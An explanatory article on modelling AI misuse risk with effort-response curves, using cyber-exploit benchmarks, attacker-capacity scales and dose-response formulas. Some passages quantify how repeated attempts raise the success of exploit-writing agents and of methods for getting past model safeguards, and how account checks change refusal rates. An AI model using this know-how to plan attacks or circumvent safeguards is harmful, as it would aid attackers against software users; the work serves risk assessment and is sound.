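# Entering AI capability into risk models as an effort-response curve

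## Why a yes-or-no capability entry misstates risk

An effort-response curve gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at a harmful task as a function of the effort they spend on it. In risk models for AI misuse, it replaces the capability flag, which records only whether an AI system has a dangerous capability. Analysts use these models to estimate how much harm people will do with a system's help, and so to judge whether its developer should release it and with what protections. Most of the published data that could go into such a curve come from cyber tasks, such as finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it.

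### Where capability enters a risk model

The usual starting point is a multiplication:

risk = attack frequency × probability of success × harm per success

Multiplying the number of attacks per year by the probability that an attack succeeds and the harm in dollars gives an expected loss in dollars per year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, applies this form to AI. It splits frequency into the number of attackers, whether people or groups, and the number of attempts each makes per year, because AI can affect the two separately. AI may draw in new attackers, and it may let each attacker work faster. The paper breaks the probability of success into a chain of steps that must all succeed. AI can also affect the harm, for instance by raising the ransom a criminal group can extract.

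Access to an AI system can therefore change every term in the equation. The system's capability matters most in the middle term, the attackers' success rate, which is a number between 0 and 1. A capability flag allows only two settings for that term. If the flag is off, the analyst keeps the success rate that attackers had without AI. If it is on, the analyst switches to a higher rate but has to choose that rate without any help from the flag.

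### How a test result becomes a flag

Yes-or-no capability entries come mostly from the safety frameworks of AI companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each area of danger. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and develop working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in many well-defended systems with no human help. The company first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report, which an internal group of company leaders weighs with other evidence. This takes plenty of judgement, but the group either asks for deeper study or gives a yes-or-no finding on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

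OpenAI went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026 with a model named Astra. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September it had made up its mind, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the grounds. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. On 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it succeeded much more often than its predecessor while writing far less text. In trials led by experts it also broke out of a hardened browser using flaws that nobody had known about. A risk model could have made good use of those success rates and of the amount of text behind them. The label "Critical" carries neither. (The framework may not keep this form: OpenAI said in August that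 it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).)

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, specifies the type of attacker in some of the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. This detail is useful because the same model may be dangerous when used by one group and nearly useless to another. Each threshold still requires a yes-or-no answer, which can be hard to give when a model is close to the line. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this difficulty for a different threshold, on automating AI research, writing that "confidently ruling out this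 threshold is becoming increasingly difficult".

These company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Murray and colleagues object that the frameworks limit capability, which is only the source of a risk, rather than the risk itself. The limits therefore leave out who attacks, whom they attack and by what route.

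### What repetition does to a small probability

Suppose that an attacker using an AI system makes independent attempts at a task, each with a 1% chance of success. An attempt runs from a fresh start to success, failure or the budget limit. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
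|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

If a model succeeds at a task on 1% of independent tries, a tester who runs the task once has a 99% chance of seeing it fail. A tester who runs it ten times still has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures. After seeing only failures, either tester would report a weak capability or none, and the yes-or-no entry would be "no". An attacker who can automate 300 tries has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

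In a hypothetical year, attackers run 20 campaigns, where a campaign is all the attempts one attacker makes towards one goal, and each successful campaign costs its victim $5 million. The expected annual loss is $1 million if every attacker tries once, $9.6 million if each tries ten times, and $95 million if each tries 300 times. A capability entry of "no" adds nothing to the estimate, however many attempts attackers make. If the analyst reads "yes" as certain success, the estimate is always $100 million, which is about right for attackers who try 300 times but a hundred times too high for those who try once.

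When all the attempts in a campaign pursue the same goal, they belong in the probability term, and frequency should count campaigns. Leaving the probability at 1% and counting every attempt in the frequency term would give 20 campaigns × 300 attempts × 0.01, or 60 successes a year, and a loss of $300 million. That calculation is correct only if each attempt targets a different victim, because an attacker pursuing a single goal needs to get in only once.

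The companies know that a test can understate what attackers will manage. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the strongest settings and with the best supporting software available, and still treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in use. In a 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked "best-of-N" (taking several answers from the model and keeping the best), though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Stronger testing brings the measurement closer to what a determined attacker would get, but it still measures capability at only one level of effort.

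### The curve

The effort-response curve is a function p(*e*, *a*) that gives the probability that an attacker of type *a* succeeds at a stated task in a campaign of total effort *e*. Effort includes the number of attempts and elicitation effort, which is the work of improving a model's performance through better tools, prompts, agent software or further training. It can also include the token budget, the maximum amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt. An attacker type is a class of attackers with similar skill, money, time and access.

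For any one type of attacker, the curve can only rise or stay level as effort grows, since an attacker who has succeeded by the hundredth attempt has also succeeded by the two-hundredth. It may never reach 1, because some tasks may be beyond a given attacker however much effort they make. The formula 1 − 0.99ⁿ is about the simplest such curve, with a single attacker type and effort measured as the number of attempts, n. Uplift, the increase in success due to the AI system, becomes the gap between the curves for the same attackers with and without the system. The size of that gap can vary with the level of effort.

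A yes-or-no entry records only whether the effort-response curve reaches a cutoff at one level of effort for one type of attacker. Anyone who has the curve can work out the entry, but can't reconstruct the curve from the entry alone.

The effort-response curve predates the AI systems it now describes. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) objected that the Orange Book, a US Department of Defense standard that graded computer systems by level, did not show that a system with a higher grade would resist attack better. They borrowed from reliability engineering, which measures the time until a machine fails, and replaced time with the attacker's effort, which included money, elapsed time, experience and ability. Their "security function", R(*e*), is the probability that the next breach will take more effort than *e*, so the effort-response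 curve is 1 − R(*e*) for a given type of attacker. They left the amount of effort attackers spend over a year as a separate problem. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, described a pilot experiment to gather the missing data, and Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, later computed how hard it would be for an attacker to defeat the security of a large working system. Ackerman, Cybenko and colleagues (2024), in *QUARL*, took up the same question for language models, asking how much effort an adversary needs to find and exploit a weakness. The effort-response curve also derives from the dose-response curve of toxicology, which plots the share of organisms that react to a substance against the dose they receive. Effort corresponds to the dose, and success to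 the reaction.

### The case for a single number

Releasing a model is a yes-or-no decision that a curve does not settle, and a rule that turns test results into one figure makes it easier. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, published by the security firm Irregular, sets out such a rule. Testers sort their tasks by difficulty, run each one several times and plot the success rate at each difficulty. The line usually starts near 100% on the easy tasks, drops through a middle zone and ends near zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the line crosses a success rate chosen beforehand, say 10%. Analysts then compare this level with a threat model, which lists the combinations of capabilities that would make a given attack possible. A system that meets any one combination counts as posing the risk.

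Irregular grants that this throws away detail, but argues that "a decision-relevant number is needed for practical reasons". That is a good defence for running a gate, because a cutoff that everyone agreed to in advance is harder to dispute once the results are in, and engineers can plan around a level. The problem arises when the same number is also used in the risk equation.

Irregular's line has task difficulty on its horizontal axis, whereas the effort-response curve has effort, and a model's level depends on its success rate per attempt. Two models that both reach a 10% success rate on tasks of difficulty six, but not on tasks of difficulty seven, get the same level. But suppose one model succeeds in 9% of attempts at the harder tasks and the other in 0.1%. Given 50 independent attempts at such a task, the first has a 99% chance of solving it and the second has a 5% chance. The level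 also doesn't account for the attacker's skill and tools. Specialists with good tools usually run these tests, and a novice with the same model may do much worse.

A yes-or-no entry also needs a cutoff, and people choose very different ones. In the SaferAI method, Murray and colleagues ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest a model can do, meaning that the model solves it more than 90% of the time, and then to estimate an attacker's chance of success with that model's help. A task that a model solves half the time is beyond its ability by this standard but within it by Irregular's 10% cutoff. The SaferAI method produces a probability with a range around it, which is much better than a yes-or-no entry. But the experts have to use their own judgement to estimate what a patient attacker could get from tasks that the model solves 20% of the time, or 1% of the time.

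### Chance and ignorance

A curve can be uncertain in two ways. Aleatory uncertainty is variation that the model treats as chance, drawn afresh for each attempt, campaign or target. Even if the success rate is known to be exactly 1%, no amount of study will reveal whether the next attempt will work. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of a fixed fact, such as whether the rate is 1% or 0.1%. It affects all attempts together, but evidence can reduce it, and in this example a few thousand more test runs would probably settle the question. Littlewood and colleagues made the same distinction for machines. A machine with a constant failure rate fails at random moments, but nobody knows the rate exactly, so an analyst must also describe a belief about what it is.

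Treating uncertainty about the success rate as if it were chance variation between attempts changes the estimated risk. Suppose an analyst thinks that success rates of 1% and 0.1% per attempt are equally likely. The probability of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is 95% at the first rate and 26% at the second, which averages to about 60%. Using the average rate of 0.55% instead gives 81%, which is too high because the true rate is either 1% for all 300 attempts or 0.1% for all of them. The 60% is also not the share of campaigns that would succeed. If the same rate holds for every attacker, that share would be either nearly all or about a quarter.

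## Defining success, effort and attacker type

Measuring p(*e*, *a*) requires first deciding what counts as success, what unit to measure effort in and which type of attacker to consider. The same test runs can produce a high curve or a flat line at zero, depending on these choices.

### The success event

The event counted as success can be a single task, one step of an attack, or the whole chain up to the point of harm. The choice matters a lot on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test on which Astra scored 100%. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the V8 engine, and software checks its work for 16 capabilities in five tiers, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 41 flaws. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only two models reached the top tier, Anthropic's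 Claude Mythos Preview on 21 flaws and another model on two. Every model would therefore be near the top on a curve for the lowest tier, and nearly all would be at zero on one for the highest.

A risk model should define success as the event that its harm term assumes has happened. If the analyst has estimated the cost of losing a company's customer records, then success means getting the records, and crashing a program does not count. A benchmark's headline score can be a misleading measure of this success. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) scores agents on four stages in sequence: producing an input that crashes a program, writing a patch that stops the crash, getting the patched program through its tests, and fixing the flaw that the testers had in mind. Only the first stage is an attacker's work, since the other three measure repair.

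The number of successes also depends on how each attempt is judged. In ExploitGym, a test built on 898 known flaws, the agent must fetch a secret string that it can read only after breaking in, and a second model decides whether it used the intended flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had 157 successes with that second check and 226 without it. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had 15 with it and 36 without. An attacker does not care which flaw lets them in, so the counts without the second check suit a risk model better, unless the unintended routes exist only in the test set-up.

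The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt worked. The formula 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *q* is the success rate per attempt, assumes this because it counts a campaign of *n* attempts as successful if any of them works. Recognising success is usually easy in hacking. Where it is impossible, an attacker who picks blindly among 100 answers is no better off than one who asked for a single answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that on HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

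A long attack can be modeled with one curve or several. Murray and colleagues split an attack into steps small enough for an expert to estimate, because narrow steps are easier to judge and to match with a benchmark. They warn that splitting too finely misses attack routes that nobody wrote down, and that experts may each picture a different mechanism for the same step.

The curve also depends on whether attackers can keep their progress. Suppose an attack has three steps, each of which works one time in five. If any failure sends the attacker back to the start, a full attempt succeeds 0.8% of the time, so the attacker needs 125 attempts on average, or 155 tries at individual steps. An attacker who can retry just the failed step needs only 15 tries on average. Multiplying the three per-attempt probabilities together is correct for the first attacker but badly understates the second attacker's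 chance of success.

The number of steps a model completes does not show whether its attack succeeded. AISI tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. The best single run reached 22 steps, so every run failed if success means completing the attack.

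### Units of effort

Attempts are the easiest unit to count, but the count means little unless all attempts are the same size. An attacker can put the same number of tokens into one long attempt or divide them among several short ones, and the results may differ. No model that AISI tested could finish the 32-step network with a budget below 30 million tokens, so three attempts at 10 million tokens each would all fail, even though together they use as many tokens as one attempt at 30 million.

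Tokens are better for comparing long tasks with short ones. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. But tokens and actions are not equivalent across models, so money is a better measure for comparing one model with another. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of 39 puzzles from hacking contests. GPT-5.5 used about 21 tool calls per attempt and DeepSeek v4 Flash about 145, yet the cost per attempt works out at 36 cents for GPT-5.5 and 42 cents for DeepSeek.

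Those prices cover only the model's text, not the machines or the time of whoever runs the agent. Effort should include working hours whenever a person has to set up the attack, read the output or step in. Elapsed time needs its own limit, because defenders may fix a flaw before the attacker is ready. Running attempts in parallel reduces total elapsed time, but it can't shorten a single attempt in which each step depends on the last.

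It is safest to record attempts, tokens, hours and dates, and to convert them into money at the end, because prices change quickly. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. A curve drawn only in dollars would then be out of date, with no way to correct it.

### Repeated effort and one-off effort

Some effort recurs with every attempt, such as the tokens the model uses, and spending more of it moves an attacker along a curve. Other effort is made once, such as building better agent software or training the model further, and it usually raises the whole curve. AISI has acknowledged that a cap of 2.5 million tokens and simple agent software both hold down success rates in one of its test suites.

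Let an attacker have a total budget *B*, spend *F* of it on preparation, and pay *c* for each attempt. If attempts are independent and preparation lifts the success rate per attempt to *q*(*F*), then

p = 1 − (1 − *q*(*F*))^((*B* − *F*)/*c*)

In the hypothetical case below, each attempt costs $10, and $400 of preparation raises the success rate from 1% to 3%.

| Total budget | No preparation | $400 of preparation |
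|---|---|---|
| $500 | 39% | 26% |
| $1,000 | 63% | 84% |
| $2,000 | 87% | 99% |

Preparation is worthwhile once the budget passes about $600. If attackers divide their money well, a curve plotted against total effort follows whichever column is higher. The $400 spent on preparation also serves every later campaign, so an attacker who plans ten campaigns should count it as $40 each. If somebody publishes the improved software, the cost of preparation falls to nearly nothing and everyone moves to the higher curve.

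In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, priced both kinds of effort. They assumed an attacker with an openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, no outside help, and eight GPU-hours on H100 data-centre chips, which cost about $36. Their main test was InterCode-CTF, a collection of puzzles from a hacking contest for high-school students. They removed 10 broken puzzles and kept 54 for practice and 36 for testing.

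The attacker could use computing power to improve the agent in five ways. During the attack, the attacker could make more attempts, allow more rounds of action within each attempt, or have the model revise its own instructions after each failure. Before the attack, the attacker could train the model on its own successful practice runs or have it redesign the agent's workflow.

The paper's headline result is that eight GPU-hours improve performance by more than 40% in relative terms. The unimproved agent solved 58% of the test puzzles in a single attempt, so a 40% gain brings it to about 81%, a rise of about 23 percentage points. A separate count of failures is consistent with this. When the model revised its instructions after each failure, the average number of unsolved puzzles fell from 16.2 of 36 after one round to 6.7 after ten, so the share solved rose from 55% to 81%.

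But most of that gain is movement along a curve, because the baseline allows one attempt and the improved figure allows many. Plain repetition did almost as well, leaving 7.0 puzzles unsolved after ten attempts. Redesigning the workflow did raise the curve, but by less. Two rounds of redesign cut failures in a single attempt from 16.2 to 13.2, which raised the share solved from 55% to 63%. One-off effort such as training can also change the slope of a curve. The version that trained longest did better on its first attempt at the practice puzzles, but its answers became less varied, and it did worse over many attempts.

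Wei and colleagues also distinguish targets that are the same at every attempt, such as a file on the attacker's own computer, from targets that are affected by earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures. They allow only one attempt on the second kind. If effort is measured in attempts, the curve for such a target has a single point, and the attacker can improve their chances only by preparing better or by working longer within that attempt.

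The study's figures are out of date. Its agent failed about 37 of Cybench's 40 puzzles in a single attempt, but by July 2026 Kassianik and colleagues had found that DeepSeek v4 Flash, another open-weight model, solved 86% of a 39-puzzle version. The method remains useful because it counts preparation and repeated attempts against the same budget. In *The "Bubble" of Risk*, Wei calls computing an "imperfect, but convenient" measure for this purpose.

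### Attacker types

RAND, a US research organisation, devised the most common scale of attackers in this field for a 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft. The scale has five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each level describes the most that a single operation can draw on, and includes everything in the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same definitions.

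| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; insiders have far fewer resources but real access |
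| OC4: leading state groups | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state help |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND acknowledges that the scale combines funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure into a single dimension. An effort-response curve has to separate them. Skill, existing tools and access change the curve, because they alter what an attacker gets from the same attempt. Money, staff numbers and patience mostly change how far along the curve the attacker goes. An analyst who draws a higher curve for OC3 because such groups have $1 million, and then has them spend that $1 million moving along it, counts the money twice. It is cleaner to take skill, tools and access from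 the OC level and put the budget in the effort distribution, which describes how much attackers of each type will spend.

AI may bring the curves of different attackers closer together. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. AISI got gains of up to 59% on its simulated networks by raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, which requires no technical sophistication from the operator. This is good evidence that skill matters less than it did, but it doesn't show that skill no longer matters. Engineers at an AI company are not typical amateurs, and they have colleagues who know how to run the model well.

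Access can matter more than skill. When Kassianik and colleagues first ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench, it refused in 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4%. After their account passed an identity check, it scored 87.2%. The comparison was not controlled, and the model's score on a defensive test fell over the same period, so something besides the check may have changed. Still, a specification that names the model but not the kind of account could misstate the score by a factor of nine.

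RAND also scored how feasible various attacks are for each level, but an analyst can't copy those scores onto a curve because they also reflect whether the target has the weakness and whether the attacker would be willing to attack. Willingness belongs in the number of campaigns and the effort distribution, since p(*e*, *a*) is conditional on the attacker having made the effort.

### Expected cost per success

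Expected cost per success is the average amount an attacker spends for each success, including spending on failed attempts. Irregular estimates it by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeeded. If every attempt costs *c* and succeeds independently with probability *q*, the expected cost per success is *c*/*q*. At $10 an attempt and a 1% success rate, it is $1,000.

Ten dollars per attempt is a realistic price. AISI paid roughly that much for an average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, according to its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. (Cost per success also depends on the token limit, first falling and then rising as the limit goes up.) An attacker could make 100 attempts for $1,000, but about 37% of attackers who did so would fail every time.

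The cost per success must include the cost of failed attempts. In one of Irregular's tests, a model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of attempts, at $3.81 per attempt, so the cost per success was $224. The successful attempts alone cost $2.87 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal. Using that figure would make the attack look 78 times cheaper than it is.

The cost per success also depends on which event counts as a success. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have identified that run in advance. If only that flaw counts, the cost per success was close to $20,000. The same runs produced several dozen other findings, and counting all of those brings the cost per success down to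 several hundred dollars.

Papers do not always use the same divisor to calculate cost per success. Kassianik and colleagues report $1.16 per solve for GPT-5.5, but they divide the bill for three attempts at every puzzle by the average number of puzzles solved in one pass. Dividing the same bill by the number of successful attempts gives about $0.39. If no attempt succeeds, cost per success is undefined, and the tester should report the total spent, because failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than failure after $2.

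### When money is a poor unit

Cost per success is a useful measure for attackers who can try many targets, or try one target many times, without much consequence. It is much less useful for a spy agency attacking one live system. As Irregular notes, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, close the route or cause a political row, so the chance of success in the first few attempts matters far more than the cost of a hundred. Some exploits can be used only once, which is why Cheng and colleagues stress that they must work reliably.

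Some of what an attack requires also cannot be bought, or cannot be bought by every attacker. A novice who cannot reproduce the testers' software spends more per success than the tests suggest, and may never succeed at any price. Hiring an expert could solve that problem, but it also reveals the plan to another person. States, by contrast, have already paid for their tools, so one more operation costs them far less than building the capability did. The market price of an exploit is therefore a poor guide to what they would spend.

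In all these cases, the analyst can use dollars to measure what money can buy and treat the other constraints as conditions on the curve. The analyst can model fear of detection as a cap on the number of attempts, and include scarce skill or special access in the attacker type.

### A specification for one curve

The specification below uses AISI's 32-step network, which is called The Last Ones. The attacker, prices and limits are illustrative.

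| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Success event | The agent completes all 32 steps within one attempt |
| Judge | An automatic check of the final step; partial progress counts as failure |
| Target | A fresh copy of the network for each attempt, with no defenders responding |
| Attacker type | OC2 skill, tools and access: one capable professional with personal infrastructure and no way in beforehand |
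| AI system | One named model version, through an ordinary unverified account; refusals count as failures |
| Attempt | Up to 100 million tokens |
| One-off effort | $1,000 of setting up, the same for every point on the curve |
| Repeated effort | 1 to 450 attempts at $20 each, with tokens and the date of the prices on record |
| Limits on a campaign | $10,000 and four weeks |
| Comparison for uplift | The same attacker, budget and time without the AI system |

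With these entries fixed, a campaign of *n* attempts takes an effort of *e* = $1,000 + $20*n*, and p(*e*, OC2) is the probability that at least one of the *n* attempts completes all 32 steps.

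## Choosing a mathematical form for the curve

The specification for The Last Ones defines what the curve measures but not its shape, so an analyst still needs a formula for how the chance of success grows between the first attempt and the 450th. Two formulas that give the same chance on the first attempt can differ threefold by the hundredth.

### One success rate for every attempt

The simplest form is the fixed-rate formula from the earlier examples, in which attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability, *q*:

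P(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 1%, the 63% chance after 100 attempts rises to 99.996% after 1,000. Each attempt adds a little less than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones failed.

This is a fair description of one model making fresh starts on one unchanging target. It is inaccurate when *q* is an average over many targets, as a benchmark score is. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models answer the same problems up to 10,000 times each. Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model, solved competitive programming problems in 0.02% of single attempts. If every problem had that success rate, 10,000 attempts at each would have solved 86% of them, but the model solved only 7.1%. A larger model equipped with agent software resolved 15.9% of a set of real software issues at the first attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. At a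 fixed rate, it would have resolved practically all of them by then.

Brown and colleagues fitted their curves with exp(*ak*ᵇ), where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are constants chosen to match the data. The equation fitted most models and tasks well, but it fitted one model poorly on a set of formal proofs. They had borrowed it from work on training compute, so it doesn't explain why the curves have this shape.

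### A different rate for each target

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by examining each problem separately. Success on any single problem followed the fixed-rate formula. The average rose more slowly because success rates differed greatly between problems, and those with very low rates stayed unsolved long after the rest had been solved.

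The usual way to describe such variation is a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to *q*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *q*)^(*b* − 1), and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose each target has its own success rate, which stays the same for every attempt on that target, and that these rates follow a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. The probability that *n* attempts on a randomly chosen target all fail is then the average of (1 − *q*)ⁿ over the distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − *q*)ⁿ simply raises *b* by *n*, so the average is a ratio of two beta functions, B(*a*, *b* + *n*)/B(*a*, *b*). Written with the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to fractions, this is

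F(*n*) = Γ(*a* + *b*) Γ(*b* + *n*) / [Γ(*b*) Γ(*a* + *b* + *n*)]

F(*n*) can also be derived without calculus. After *j* failures on a target, the updated distribution for its success rate is Beta(*a*, *b* + *j*), so the next attempt fails with probability (*b* + *j*)/(*a* + *b* + *j*). Multiplying these fractions for *j* from 0 to *n* − 1 gives F(*n*). For Beta(0.1, 9.9), the first attempt has a 1% chance of success. After 100 failures, the next has a chance of 0.1/110, or about 0.09%. The chance falls because a target that has survived 100 attempts is probably one of the hard ones, not because the target has become harder.

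For large *n*, the failure probability is close to [Γ(*a* + *b*)/Γ(*b*)] × *n*^(−*a*), as *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows in detail. (Replacing *n* with *n* + *b* + (*a* − 1)/2 makes the approximation good for small *n* too.) The exponent *a* therefore controls how quickly the failure probability falls as the number of attempts grows. When *a* is 0.1, making ten times as many attempts cuts the failure probability by only about a fifth, and halving it takes about a thousand times as many.

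*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already used a beta distribution to derive a power law of this kind. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the distribution need not be a beta. Under mild conditions, failure falls as *n*^(−*a*) in the long run if, and only if, the density of success rates near zero behaves like *q*^(*a* − 1). The long-run curve therefore depends on how many targets are nearly impossible, and hardly at all on the easy ones. They also explained why one model's curve rose faster than any power law in data on attempts to get round the safeguards of several models. The testers succeeded on every request to that model within their budget, so it lacked the very hard cases that produce a power law.

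### Why the same average gives different risks

All three distributions in the table below have an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

| Attempts on one target | Every target at 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 91% | 37% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% |

Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), only about 18% of targets have a success rate above 1%, yet they account for 93% of the successes on first attempts. More than half of all targets have a rate below one in 10,000. The first few dozen attempts succeed against most of the easy targets, and further attempts go largely to targets where success is very rare. If every target had a 1% rate, there would be no such hard targets, and repeated attempts would eventually succeed against all of them.

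This difference changes the estimate of harm. In the earlier example, attackers ran 20 campaigns a year and each success cost $5 million. If each campaign makes 100 attempts on its own target, the expected annual loss is $63 million with a fixed rate and $22 million with Beta(0.1, 9.9). For a given average, the fixed rate always gives the highest chance of success, because the chance that all *n* attempts fail, (1 − *q*)ⁿ, is a convex function of *q*, so any variation in *q* raises its average. An analyst who uses the fixed-rate form with a benchmark's average score will therefore tend to overstate the chance that repeated attempts succeed.

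This holds only if the attacker stays with one target. Someone who makes a single attempt on each of 100 randomly chosen targets has a 63% chance of at least one success under all three distributions, because each attempt then has an independent 1% chance of success. The fixed-rate formula therefore suits a criminal group that will take any victim well, while the table applies to a group that wants one particular company's records.

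Variation can also reverse a ranking. Feng and colleagues compared two methods of getting past a model's safeguards and found that the one with the lower success rate on the first attempt had the higher success rate by the fifteenth. If a risk model ranks attackers' methods or AI systems by their score on one attempt, the order can be wrong for anyone who keeps trying.

The beta form still requires the attempts on each target to be independent. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) fit the distribution directly to counts of attempts and successes in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They note that assuming independence excludes agents that learn from their earlier tries, for instance by repairing code after an error message. This may not matter much for some agents, since in the Princeton tests on hacking puzzles, revising the instructions after each failure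 did barely better than plain repetition. A simple check is whether any attempt adds more to the curve than the one before. This cannot happen if attempts are independent, whatever the mix of targets, so a curve on which the tenth attempt adds more than the first must involve learning or some kind of build-up.

### The same formulas in microbiology

Microbiologists use the same two forms to estimate the risk of infection from contaminated food or water. Each organism that a person swallows is an attempt, and the dose is the number of attempts. In the exponential model, every organism has the same probability *r* of surviving to cause an infection, and the number swallowed varies at random (by a Poisson distribution) around an average dose *x*. The chance of infection is

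1 − e^(−*rx*)

For small *q*, (1 − *q*)ⁿ is almost equal to e^(−*qn*), so this formula nearly matches the fixed-rate one. With *q* at 1% and 100 attempts, the fixed-rate formula gives 63.2% and the exact formula gives 63.4%.

The beta-Poisson model lets *r* vary from one exposure to the next by a beta distribution. Its exact formula is awkward to compute, and analysts normally use the approximation

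1 − (1 + *x*/*b*)^(−*a*)

Brouwer, Weir and colleagues (2017), in *Dose-response relationships for environmentally mediated infectious disease transmission models*, say the approximate beta-Poisson formula is valid when *b* is much larger than 1 and *a*/*b* is much smaller than 1. For Beta(0.1, 9.9), the formula gives 21% at a dose of 100 and 37% at 1,000, close to the values in the table.

Dose-response curves for real pathogens show how much the choice of form matters. *Integrating microbial source tracking with quantitative microbial risk assessment*, a study of two Florida beaches, uses an exponential curve for the parasite *Giardia*, with *r* = 0.01982, and a beta-Poisson curve for *Campylobacter* bacteria, with *a* = 0.145 and *b* = 7.59. At a dose of one organism, both give a swimmer about a 2% chance of infection. At a dose of 100, the chance is 86% for *Giardia* and 32% for *Campylobacter*,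 and at 1,000 it is nearly 100% for *Giardia* but only 51% for *Campylobacter*.

*The Effect of Ongoing Exposure Dynamics in Dose Response Relationships* reports that an exponential curve fit data from rotavirus experiments on 62 men poorly because it rose to certainty too quickly. Unlike the exponential curve, the beta-Poisson curve can stay at intermediate probabilities while the dose grows by several powers of ten.

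Brouwer and colleagues also warn that the exact beta-Poisson formula is correct only if the dose counts single infectious organisms, because changing the unit changes the shape of the curve. The beta formula for attempts has the same limitation, so an analyst who redefines an attempt, say from 10 million tokens to 50 million, has to estimate *a* and *b* again.

### Targets that never yield

In every form so far, the chance of success approaches 1 if the attacker tries for long enough. Some tasks may be impossible for a given model, because it lacks a piece of knowledge or because the target has no flaw. If a share *s* of targets is solvable and the rest are not, the curve becomes

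P(*n*) = *s* × [1 − F(*n*)]

where F(*n*) is the probability that *n* attempts on a solvable target all fail. The curve levels off at *s*.

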